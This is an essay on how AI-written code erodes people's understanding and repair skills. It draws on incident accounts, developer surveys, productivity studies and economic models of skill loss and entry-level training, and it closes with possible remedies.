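Suppose the reminder program checks its log before sending each text, so that nobody gets the same text twice if the computer restarts halfway through. A year later the practice manager wants a shorter log, and an AI agent makes the program clear it at every start. The program works until the computer next restarts while reminders are going out, and dozens of patients get a second text. A careful agent would probably notice that the program reads the log, but it couldn't find out why if nobody had written the reason down.

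Programmers now often describe this kind of missing understanding as a debt. Cognitive debt is the loss of recall, understanding and sense of ownership that builds up in people when an AI system does their work. Comprehension debt usually means the gap between how much code a team has and how much of it anyone understands. Both differ from technical debt, which a programmer can take on knowingly by choosing a shortcut. The comparison with debt is imperfect, because a team may never have to make up the missing understanding. Nobody needs to understand a program that is never changed and never fails, and when somebody does need to understand one, an AI agent can now do some of the reading.

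In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk about AI in software failures, the incident manager J. Paul Reed describes an anonymous case similar to Naur's. A company was moving a service between two programming languages, Java and Go, while running both versions. The Go version left some data untagged because it didn't handle an unusual case. Its author had left the company long before, and the team responsible knew very little Go, so they asked an AI system to translate the relevant part of the Java version into Go.

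The translated code caused a second incident. It had no tests, because nobody had asked for any, and the team struggled to review code in a language they didn't know. They had to deploy the service two or three times and then spent days clearing up. Reed thinks the AI-written code made the original incident two or three times as long, but can't prove it. The company may well have had a Go programmer in another team, and Reed says the person coordinating the response would probably have found one if the team had mentioned that they were relying on AI.

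### How team conventions can help

Even people who program for a living often can't explain what AI has written for them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Of these, 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand afterwards, and all but one had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. The share was around 10% among people with up to seven years' experience and about half among those with more.

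The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. Partway through, they asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others couldn't find it. How well the developers did depended on what they had written or deliberately read, not on their seniority.

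Two developers who had typed almost none of the code were exceptions, working as fast as the people who had written everything by hand. Both used their team's shared instruction file, which made the agent arrange its code in the team's usual way, so they knew where to look.

Convention gave these two developers some of the understanding that Naur thought people got by building a program themselves. But the test involved only two people and a small, new application, and it took place within the hour. A convention also helps developers find code more than it helps them understand why the code is there. A developer could use it to find the file that decides who gets a text, but not to learn whether the program skips Monday's patients on purpose.

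The instruction file also has to be good. One person who downloaded a public file got the wrong folder layout and inconsistent names. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 such files, which found that more than 99% had at least one flaw and that early flaws were rarely corrected. Writing a good file takes someone who already understands how the team's programs work together.

### A fault the AI cannot repair

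Willison (2026) quotes a hypothetical sketch by Florian Herrengt of a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. The AI system can't find the cause, and the person who built the feature, when asked where its data comes from, says, "I don't know. Let me ask Claude." The basketball club's app is a real, small-scale example of such a failure, since Brent's cousin could not get it working again by prompting.

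Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, gives a better-documented example from the company in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The servers save their work on the earlier text in a cache so they don't have to repeat it for every token. When the cache fails, they have to process a lot of text again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors begin.

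Whenever Palcuie asked about such a graph, Claude answered that traffic had grown and the company needed more servers. It had mistaken an effect of the fault for its cause. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects similar ones in other situations. An engineer who has seen the fault before knows to check the cache, but a new one would probably believe Claude and add servers while the cache stayed broken.

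Palcuie gave the talk in early 2026, and newer models may not make this mistake. Even at the time, Claude sometimes did better than the experts. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images each, sent by about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug. In another case, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months used Claude to find the source of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs.

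An AI system can help an inexperienced person handle one fault faster than an expert, then mislead the same person about the next. In a study of nurses that Reed describes, the most accurate AI predictions improved the nurses' performance by 53% to 67% compared with working alone, while the most misleading ones made it 96% to 120% worse. The nurses coped better when the AI explained the evidence without recommending a conclusion, because they then had to reach their own.

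Staff at the AI companies also report losing track of their own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who says, "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". An OpenAI researcher known as roon says that people there still read the code a generation or so of models ago, and now have no real choice but to have one copy of the model read what another produced.

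People can often end an incident they don't understand by going back to the version that worked yesterday. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses AI to keep its services running. It warns that going back is becoming riskier. When AI helps people make changes quickly, dozens may follow the faulty one before anybody notices it, and going back also removes the bug fixes and security repairs among them. Google therefore builds in switches that turn off one part of a program, and has AI write a patch. A small practice that rarely changes its program doesn't have this problem, provided somebody kept the old version. But going back would not have helped when the disk filled up, because the program had not changed.

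### The cost of the faults that remain

Suppose a firm's software develops 100 faults a year, and AI repairs 95 of them at no noticeable cost. An expert needs 4 hours to repair each of the other five, a non-expert needs 40, and every hour of downtime costs the firm $2,000. With an expert, the five faults cost 5 × 4 × $2,000 = $40,000 a year. With a non-expert, they cost $400,000. If a better AI system repairs 99.5% of the faults, people have to repair one fault every two years, and both costs fall by 90%.

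| Share of faults AI repairs | Faults left per year | Yearly cost with an expert | Yearly cost with a non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | $4,000 | $40,000 |

The expert now gets almost no practice. Bainbridge saw this problem in automated plants, and Palcuie worries about it in software, asking what an engineer learns from approving a successful repair that the AI found. Suppose that after some years the expert is no faster than anyone else. The firm then pays $40,000 a year, the same as when it had a practised expert and a worse AI system, so the loss of skill has cancelled the benefit of the better AI.

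This depends on three assumptions, all of which may be too optimistic. The first is that the remaining faults are no harder to fix than the old ones. The AI probably repairs the easy faults, so the remaining ones will tend to be unusual. If each took an unpractised person 400 hours instead of 40, the firm would again lose an average of $400,000 a year, but as an $800,000 loss every other year, which might put it out of business.

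The number of faults may not stay at 100 either. If the firm uses AI to make ten times as many changes and each is as risky as before, it will have 1,000 faults a year. If 99.5% of those are repaired, five will be left, as at the start. Those five would give somebody practice, but without a practised expert they would again cost $400,000.

The last assumption is that a non-expert takes ten times as long as an expert. Programmers who learned a library with AI did worst on the debugging questions, but a quiz can't measure how much downtime that would cause in a real firm. Ten times could be too low, because someone who doesn't know where to start might never finish.

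People can practice without waiting for real faults. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), a report on a discussion among people who handle incidents, recommends simulations and "chaos engineering", in which engineers break parts of a system on purpose to see how the system and the engineers respond. In the example, keeping the expert's skill is still worth $36,000 a year when AI repairs 99.5% of the faults, and a few days of drills would probably cost much less.

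### Losing the AI service

When an AI service goes down, programs it has already written can keep running, so the clerk's reminders still go out at six. The outage does harm if a program breaks while the service is down, or if the program itself needs the AI to run. Palcuie says that Claude is down more often than anyone would like, and the reliability team has to repair it without Claude's help.

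If the service is down 1% of the time and its outages are unrelated to the firm's own faults, about one of the firm's 100 faults in a year will happen during an outage. If that outage lasts two hours, a firm with no expert can wait for it to end, losing about $4,000. A short outage is therefore a fairly small danger for most offices, but it would be a large one for a hospital or an airport, where two hours can be too long.

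When a service disappears for good, waiting doesn't help. AccComp's accountants took well over a year to recover after their managers withdrew FAMSyst. That software wasn't AI, but the accountants depended on it much as a vibe coder depends on AI. They struggled largely because they had no equivalent to move to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that stopped using the coding tool Cursor in February 2026. By then most of its developers who used AI were already using Claude Code, and the company's output kept rising.

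A service can also become too expensive to keep using, especially for people who pay for it themselves. At the same company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, as people used it more. That is about $10,000 a year, and a firm that gains a lot from the tool could probably afford to pay double. In Latif and colleagues' survey, a fifth of respondents paid the full cost of their AI themselves. One of the developers accepted code that looked doubtful, planning to fix any bugs later, because discarding it would have wasted the money spent on generating it. Another person switched to a cheaper model towards the end of each billing period. The cost of AI can therefore lower the quality of a program before anyone has to stop using the AI.

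### Whether many programs could fail together

One technician can help forty colleagues because they seldom all need help on the same day. That may change if a few AI models write most of the programs.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, on different days, and a few outside experts can deal with them. Now suppose one model wrote all 1,000 programs and made the same mistake in each, such as mishandling 29 February in some rare circumstance. Most years would pass without a failure, but when the circumstance arose, all the firms would fail on the same morning. The long-run average could still be ten failures a year, but the experts could help only a few of the firms. The firms could not rely on AI for the repair either if every copy of the model missed the same mistake.

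The parts of this danger have appeared separately. Wiz found the same kind of mistake, exposed keys, in many vibe-coded applications. A Claude outage affects all Claude users at once, and Reed mentions a failure at Amazon's cloud service that took down large parts of the internet, although that came from shared computers, not shared code. In none of these cases did separate firms' programs break together because one model wrote them. Wiz's examples also show why such failures might not coincide. An open database does harm only when someone finds it, and attackers find different ones at different times unless they search for the same mistake everywhere.

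Shared mistakes also matter inside a single firm, because a model that tests its own code misses the same problems it missed when writing it. Google requires its teams to keep the agent that writes code strictly separate from the agent that tests or reviews it, which stops the second agent from adopting the first one's assumptions. This separation gives less protection if both agents run on the same model.

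### More code and fewer readers

If code that nobody can explain were already failing often, the failures would probably show up at companies where AI writes most of the code. A study by He and colleagues examined one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it goes into the program. Records from 802 developers show that the average developer made 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them by the end of the study period.

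The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, InfoQ points out that the number of incidents depends on how many changes a firm makes as well as on the chance that each one fails. The researchers estimate that reverted changes per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while changes of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8, so each change was safer by this measure, but there were still more failures to deal with.

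The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A firm whose staff read less of its code could lose its understanding of its programs without any change in how often it reverts changes. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code is to maintain. An engineer reverts a change only after noticing something wrong with it, so a fault like Moltbook's would not have appeared in these figures until Wiz found it.

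AI also seems to have made less difference in old code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the company's software. In parts that dated from before 2022, the increase was about 12% and not statistically significant. Naur might have expected this, since old programs contain more decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer parts also used more modern languages, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of age and language.

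*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Successive AI tools together raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, or finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The researchers think people have become the bottleneck because they still have to review the code and decide what to release. New apps became more common in most of the app stores they examined, but people used new apps no more than before.

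These results are mixed evidence on whether software is becoming more brittle. Much of the extra code never reaches users and so can't fail them, and people still seem to be checking what is released. But each release probably has far more code behind it. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%, or about seven times as many lines per release, and nobody can read that much more code with the same care. The study measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and it doesn't cover the private software that most offices run on.

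Bodkin and colleagues also found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. They want AI companies to test whether anyone still understands the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of it and question the people responsible, who would have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. Between them, they would have to cover all the important parts. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could.

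Reports from people who handle incidents disagree more than the output figures do. Reed says AI's main effect on the job so far has been more incidents, because there is more code. Google reports faster recoveries with its own tools. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written guess at the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. A tool that gathers the evidence into one display cut it by about 44% for the kinds of incident it supports. Google produced these figures itself, but they suggest that more failures need not mean more downtime.

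Papapanagiotou and colleagues conclude that trying to preserve engineers' manual repair skills is "counterproductive", and that engineers should design the limits within which AI works. That may suit routine failures, since Google's AI can already repair minor ones by itself. But when it can't find the cause of a failure, it passes the incident to an engineer, along with a record of everything it has tried. The engineer starts with more information than before, but is in the position Bainbridge described, facing a hard problem with little practice.

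## Why firms and workers let needed skills run down

A firm may skip a few days of repair drills that could save tens of thousands of dollars a year, because the cost comes first and the savings may go to somebody else. The manager who pays for the drills may have moved on before a serious fault appears, and the engineer who took part may be working for a competitor. Economists have begun to model when people benefit from letting a skill decline even though somebody will need it.

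### A gain now and a loss later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a single worker and a decision-maker, such as a manager, who chooses how much of the work to give to an AI tool. The worker's output p is:

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

S is the worker's skill, measured as what they would produce alone. u is the share of the work given to AI, from 0 to 1, so the worker produces (1 − u)S without it. In the AI-assisted part, α is the productivity the tool provides regardless of who uses it, β is how much the worker's skill adds to that, and γ is how quickly the gains shrink as the AI takes on more of the work.

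Skill changes over time according to a second equation:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here dS/dt is the rate at which skill changes, S̄ is the skill the worker would reach by doing all the work unaided, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. The skill of someone who does half the work unaided moves towards half of S̄.

Suppose S̄ is 1 and the worker starts fully skilled, so output without AI is 1. Let α = 0.9, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. If the manager gives half the work to AI, output rises at once to 0.5 × 1 + (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.25) × 0.5 = 1.125. Skill then falls towards 0.5, and output falls with it to 0.25 + 0.475 = 0.725, more than a quarter below its level without AI.

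With these numbers, giving AI exactly half the work produces the most output on the first day. As the worker's skill falls, the share that maximizes output rises, because a less skilled worker gives up less by handing work over. A manager who keeps adjusting the share to maximize each day's output will end up giving AI 83% of the work, and output will settle at about half its original level.

| Situation | Share given to AI | Skill | Output |
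|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the work to AI, first day | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Half the work to AI, after skill settles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Manager always maximises today's output | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Better AI (α = 1.6) does everything, first day | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Better AI does everything, after skill settles | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can observe α or β directly, and other values give a lasting gain. But they show why someone with a short horizon would favour the early gain. Caosun and Aral often set the speed κ at 0.3 a year. If the AI's share stays at half, output then drops below its original level after about 15 months, but the early gains outweigh the later losses until about two years and eight months in. A manager who expects a promotion after two years therefore sees a small net gain, while one who stays for ten years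 loses about a year and a half's worth of output.

In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years gives AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it 14%. Even someone who foresees the full decline in skill may accept it because they value the early gains more than the later losses. Warning managers about skill erosion is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

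Caosun and Aral call it a trap only when the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. In their model, this can't happen to workers who choose for themselves with their whole career in mind. It can happen when a manager chooses, because the worker still lacks the skill after the manager has gone. Workers can be short-sighted too, for instance when a promotion depends on this quarter's output.

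With the better AI in the last two rows, the manager hands everything over to it, the worker is left with no fallback skill, and output settles 10% above where it began. This counts as a success in the model because the AI there never breaks down. Even if a breakdown stopped all work, average output would still be higher than before AI as long as the AI was down less than about 9% of the time. A firm that can catch up the next day might sensibly accept those breakdowns, but a hospital could not.

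The model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill, although in some of the learning trials people learned more with an assistant than without one. It leaves out any new skills that a worker might gain from working with AI. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model how much effort people choose to make, and also find that more AI help can lower productivity in the long run. In their model, productivity can also fall without any loss of skill. If an AI system sometimes fails, improving the work it does when it functions can lower average output, because people put in less effort and have less to fall back on when it fails.

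### Whom a firm keeps in practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an AI that sometimes breaks down. When the AI works, it does the job better than the worker, so a firm that keeps the worker involved loses some output today but has a more skilled worker when the AI fails.

If workers can't leave, the firm picks a skill level good enough for emergencies and gives workers just enough practice to reach it. The least skilled get the most practice, because they improve fastest and the improvement adds least to their wages. Workers who would stay above that level without practice get none, so their skills decline.

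So a firm that wants a fallback doesn't necessarily want experts. That may be right for a call centre, where somebody has to answer ordinary questions when the system is down, but it is less convincing for software repair. Singh and colleagues measure skill as the share of a standard set of tasks that a worker completes correctly, so their model leaves out faults that only an expert could fix. The faults that a good AI system fails to fix are likely to be of that kind.

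A firm is less willing to pay for practice when its AI system is more reliable, because it will need the worker less often. Reliability also makes skill harder to keep, because workers learn partly by stepping in when the system fails. With the rates of learning and forgetting from one of the paper's examples, a worker has to be involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The software that eroded the skill of AccComp's accountants hardly ever failed.

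A firm that pays for training also risks losing the skill when the worker changes jobs. The economist Gary Becker set out this problem in 1962. If any employer can use the skill, competition raises the worker's wage to match its value, and the firm that paid for the training gets nothing back. In a competitive market, workers therefore pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. Firms will share the cost only of training in skills that other employers can't use.

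The clerk with the reminder program needs both specific and general skills. Knowing what the program does each evening, and in what order, is useful only at one medical practice. But disks, permissions and processes work much the same way in every office, so by Becker's reasoning the practice has little reason to teach the clerk about them. The clerk also has little reason to pay for lessons, unless some employer will offer a higher wage for that knowledge.

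Competition for staff can also encourage training. Singh and colleagues assume that firms have to pay standard wages, so they compete by offering jobs in which people learn. Firms then give the most practice to workers whose skill is just below the AI's, because keeping them involved reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future wages more. The least skilled workers, who got the most practice when nobody could leave, may now get none.

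A firm may also do better by letting its competitor do the training. In one example with two identical firms, one keeps its workers fully in practice and the other does no training. Workers then move between them, and the firm that did no training earns 3.6% more per worker. The example shows only that free-riding is possible, since it assumes an AI system that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later.

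### Beginners' work as training

Newcomers have less to offer an employer and more to learn than experienced workers do. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI partly because they "paid the developmental cost that AI now lets others avoid". They spent years on the kind of work that firms are now giving to AI.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to an economy when the routine work done by novices disappears. In the model, novices do routine tasks alongside experts and accept lower wages in exchange for learning the experts' tacit knowledge. They later become experts themselves, as good as the best expert they worked with, or better if they have a good enough idea of their own.

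Machines can do the routine tasks that novices do while learning from experts. An expert who switches to a machine immediately produces more cheaply, but a novice loses the chance to learn. Novices might be willing to pay for that chance, but they have no savings, and it is hard to write an enforceable contract for teaching tacit knowledge. Firms therefore automate more of novices' work than is good for the economy as a whole. Output jumps, then grows more slowly because the next generation of experts has learned less.

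Ide roughly estimates the size of this effect for the United States, assuming that growth would otherwise be 2% a year and that about two thirds of it comes from passing on tacit knowledge. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. In the second case, AI first raises output by 7%, but slower growth cancels the gain within 20 years and leaves output 14% lower in 2100 than without AI.

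These figures depend heavily on how much of growth comes from tacit knowledge, which is hard to measure. If the share is one third instead of two thirds, Ide's formula gives a loss of about 0.09 points a year instead of 0.35. Ide also leaves out the new ideas that AI might produce, and says that the exercise is not a forecast. *Learning by Doing* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a century is a very long time and that nobody can predict how AI will affect work. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate for 2100, but it doesn't weaken the argument that novices learn by working beside experts.

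A firm can also keep its novices but teach them less. In another version of the paper, Ide shows that growth can fall even if no entry-level jobs are lost, when automation moves novices away from the most capable experts. AI assistants can help people who missed out on training, but they also give novices less reason to seek it.

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute, describes entry-level tasks as "the curriculum" through which people become useful later. In its model, firms can use AI to do beginners' tasks or to help managers develop new products and services, which create new tasks for beginners to learn from.

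If people learn a lot from their work, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, beginners do many tasks at low wages and learn quickly, so there are plenty of skilled managers to create more work. In the other, AI does most of the beginners' tasks, few people become skilled, and managers create little new work. When AI gets cheaper, people learn faster in the first state but may stop learning altogether in the second.

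People are better off over their whole lives in the first state, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms as a group have little reason to switch. A single firm can't do much, since most of the people it trains will eventually use their skills elsewhere. A single beginner also can't change a firm's plans by offering to work for less.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Payroll records from the United States fit part of this account. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

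The 19% is a relative figure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the rest (Catrinescu 2026, *The Capability Transfer*), so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of paying them less.

AI may not be the main reason entry-level employment has weakened. In jobs exposed to AI, the weakening began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, when interest rates were rising and technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic. A firm that needs to save money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts young people most, whatever the reason for the savings. According to Catrinescu, the European Central Bank blames the economic cycle for most of the weakness in the euro area's youth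 employment, and the OECD thinks the role of AI language models "appears to be limited".

However, an ordinary downturn doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. The gap has also kept widening long after the first cuts. AI is therefore probably responsible for some of the decline, but the payroll data can't show how much. Chandar labels the results "Correlations, not causal" in the July 2026 slides *AI and Labor Market Trends*.

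Other signs about entry-level hiring are mixed. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed, where entry-level postings in May 2026 were 7.5% lower than a year before and senior postings were 14.7% higher. Nearly a third of the applications for entry-level jobs came from people with more than ten years' experience, so beginners also face more competition. But employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before, although they had planned a cut the previous autumn.

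Even a large fall in junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage of experts. Suppose a firm has 100 senior engineers, five of whom retire each year, and one in four of its juniors becomes a senior after eight years. The firm has to hire 20 juniors a year to replace the seniors who retire. If it starts hiring only 16, it will still have 100 seniors after eight years. From then on, four juniors a year will become seniors while five seniors retire, so the firm will have 90 seniors 18 years after the cut. If AI lets each senior do a ninth more work by then, those 90 will be able to do the work of 100.

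Junior hiring could also recover without solving the problem. Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the simulation, junior jobs reach their low point in 2027. AI then becomes good enough to let juniors do work that used to need a senior, and their share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But people become senior only by practising on work that AI can't do, and the amount of that work keeps falling. The dates depend on how fast AI takes over experts' work, which Catrinescu could not measure, but the simulation suggests that the number of junior jobs is a poor measure of training.

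### What developers say

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. One of the seniors, a start-up founder, let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". The founder could not think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won.

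The same founder called the question of who would become the next senior "a serious problem" and said nobody had a solution. As in the economic models, the founder understands the danger, but keeping juniors would cost the start-up money now, and another firm might well employ them by the time they became useful.

Another senior, at a large company, said that juniors there still did and learned much the same things, but now had AI as well. Yu and Moon suggest that large firms with formal training programmes may protect beginners' work from short-term calculations. This is plausible but rests on one person's account.

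The students were under similar pressure. One had tried to do assignments without AI, but gave up because everyone else was using it and getting nearly perfect scores. A student who wants to learn more slowly and thoroughly may get a worse grade, much as a worker who wants to keep a skill may have worse results that quarter.

Some beginners do protect their skills. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Their decision to use AI depended mostly on whether they could check the result, and less on deadlines or difficulty. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". If people work this way, they will still do new tasks by hand and learn from them. But the evidence is self-reported, and participants tended to deny that they themselves depended on AI.

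### COBOL, and the opposite mistake

A shortage of experts can build up even when everyone makes sensible choices, as happened with COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. By the 1990s, students had good reason to learn newer languages, which offered more jobs and more interesting projects. Banks and governments still ran COBOL programs, but each had little reason to train new programmers because it could hire people who already knew the language. Those people then began to retire.

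In April 2020, when the pandemic brought a flood of unemployment claims, the governor of New Jersey publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Later accounts put much of the blame for the trouble on the newer website through which people filed their claims. Even so, the state had let a skill it might need in an emergency run low, since it had to ask for volunteers.

A shortage like this should partly correct itself, since scarce programmers can charge more and high pay attracts newcomers, but the correction is slow. Anyone can learn COBOL from a book, but it takes longer to learn why a particular bank's program handles a payment in an odd way, and the people who could explain it may have left before pay rises. Coding agents can now read old COBOL and explain what it does, which should make the shortage less serious than it was in 2020.

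People can also make the opposite mistake and spend years on a skill that nobody will need. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that schools are especially likely to do this. AI makes some skills easier to teach, so schools that want good results will teach more of them. AI teaches these skills well because they follow clear rules and have easily checked answers, but the same traits make them easy to automate. Schools may therefore put more effort into skills that are losing their value.

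Peterson tested the idea in a small pilot survey. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help them teach various skills, and Peterson compared their ratings with a ranking, made with AI language models, of how easily AI could replace each skill at work. For 90 skills, the two were moderately correlated (Kendall's tau of 0.377). Leaving aside ties, in a little over two thirds of pairs of skills, the one AI was expected to help teach more was also ranked as easier to replace. Both the ratings and the ranking are predictions, so the survey can't show which skills will lose their value.

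In programming, Peterson's main example, the ability to write routine code from memory is already worth less than it was. But what the clerk needed to know about full disks was true of computers in 1980 and still is. Basic knowledge of how computers work probably keeps its value longer than skill in a particular language or tool. Learning it also takes much less time than a programmer's full training, so less time is wasted if it turns out to be useless.

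### Who should pay for practice

An employer has most reason to pay for practice when a failure would be expensive and the skill is of little use elsewhere. Some employers already pay for it. Singh and colleagues mention that the oil company Shell requires new employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI, and that some institutions make people handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it.

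Caosun and Aral recommend regular practice without AI, but a small amount may not help much. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a worker who normally gives half the work to AI but works without it one day a month would keep a skill of about 0.52 instead of 0.5. But the equation for skill treats every hour of work as equally instructive. A good drill can expose an engineer in one day to several serious faults that might otherwise take years to come up, so it should teach far more than an ordinary day without AI.

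Caosun and Aral also suggest changing managers' incentives. A firm could make part of a manager's bonus depend on how skilled their staff are several years later, much as some executives wait years to receive their shares. The firm would then have to test its staff without AI. A firm could also build practice into the work, for example by having junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the AI's. This slows the work somewhat every day, so a manager judged on this quarter's output would probably drop it.

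Apprenticeships deal with Becker's problem by having beginners pay for their training through low wages. That works only if beginners can afford to live on the wages and the firm really teaches them. Some apprentices used to pay their masters in advance, but few young people today have the savings. A firm could ask trainees who leave early to repay part of the cost, though this would make it harder for them to leave a bad employer. Apprentices also need suitable work, so a firm that gives AI all its simple repairs would have to set some aside for them and accept that apprentices will take longer.

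Subsidies make sense for skills that are useful to many employers, because no single employer gets the full benefit of teaching them. Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring and training, and possibly taxes or rules to discourage firms from automating entry-level work. Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a general tax on AI, because it would also discourage firms from using AI to create new work. They would tax only the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize the creation of new ones at the same rate. A tax office would find it hard to distinguish automating existing tasks from creating new ones, since the same coding agent may do both.

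A government can also spread the risk that a skill becomes obsolete. If it supports training in ten skills and three turn out to be worthless, the other seven may still justify the cost, whereas a trainee who paid to learn one of the three loses everything they spent. But governments can keep supporting a skill long after employers stop needing it, and they can't predict any better than Peterson's schools which skills AI will replace next.

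None of these papers tested its remedy on real firms. Caosun and Aral propose an experiment in which a company would randomly assign managers bonuses based on either short-term results or several years' results. In jobs where AI erodes skill, they expect the managers with short-term bonuses to use more AI and their staff to lose more skill.

A small employer like the medical practice can't do much of this by itself. Training a clerk to repair software that breaks once every thirty weeks would be poor value, and the clerk might leave. The practice would probably do better to join with others and pay a technician a yearly fee to be available. The technician would see faults from many offices, gaining experience that no single office could provide, and would have a direct reason to stay skilled because the practices are paying for that skill. The fee would also have to cover training the technician's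 successor.
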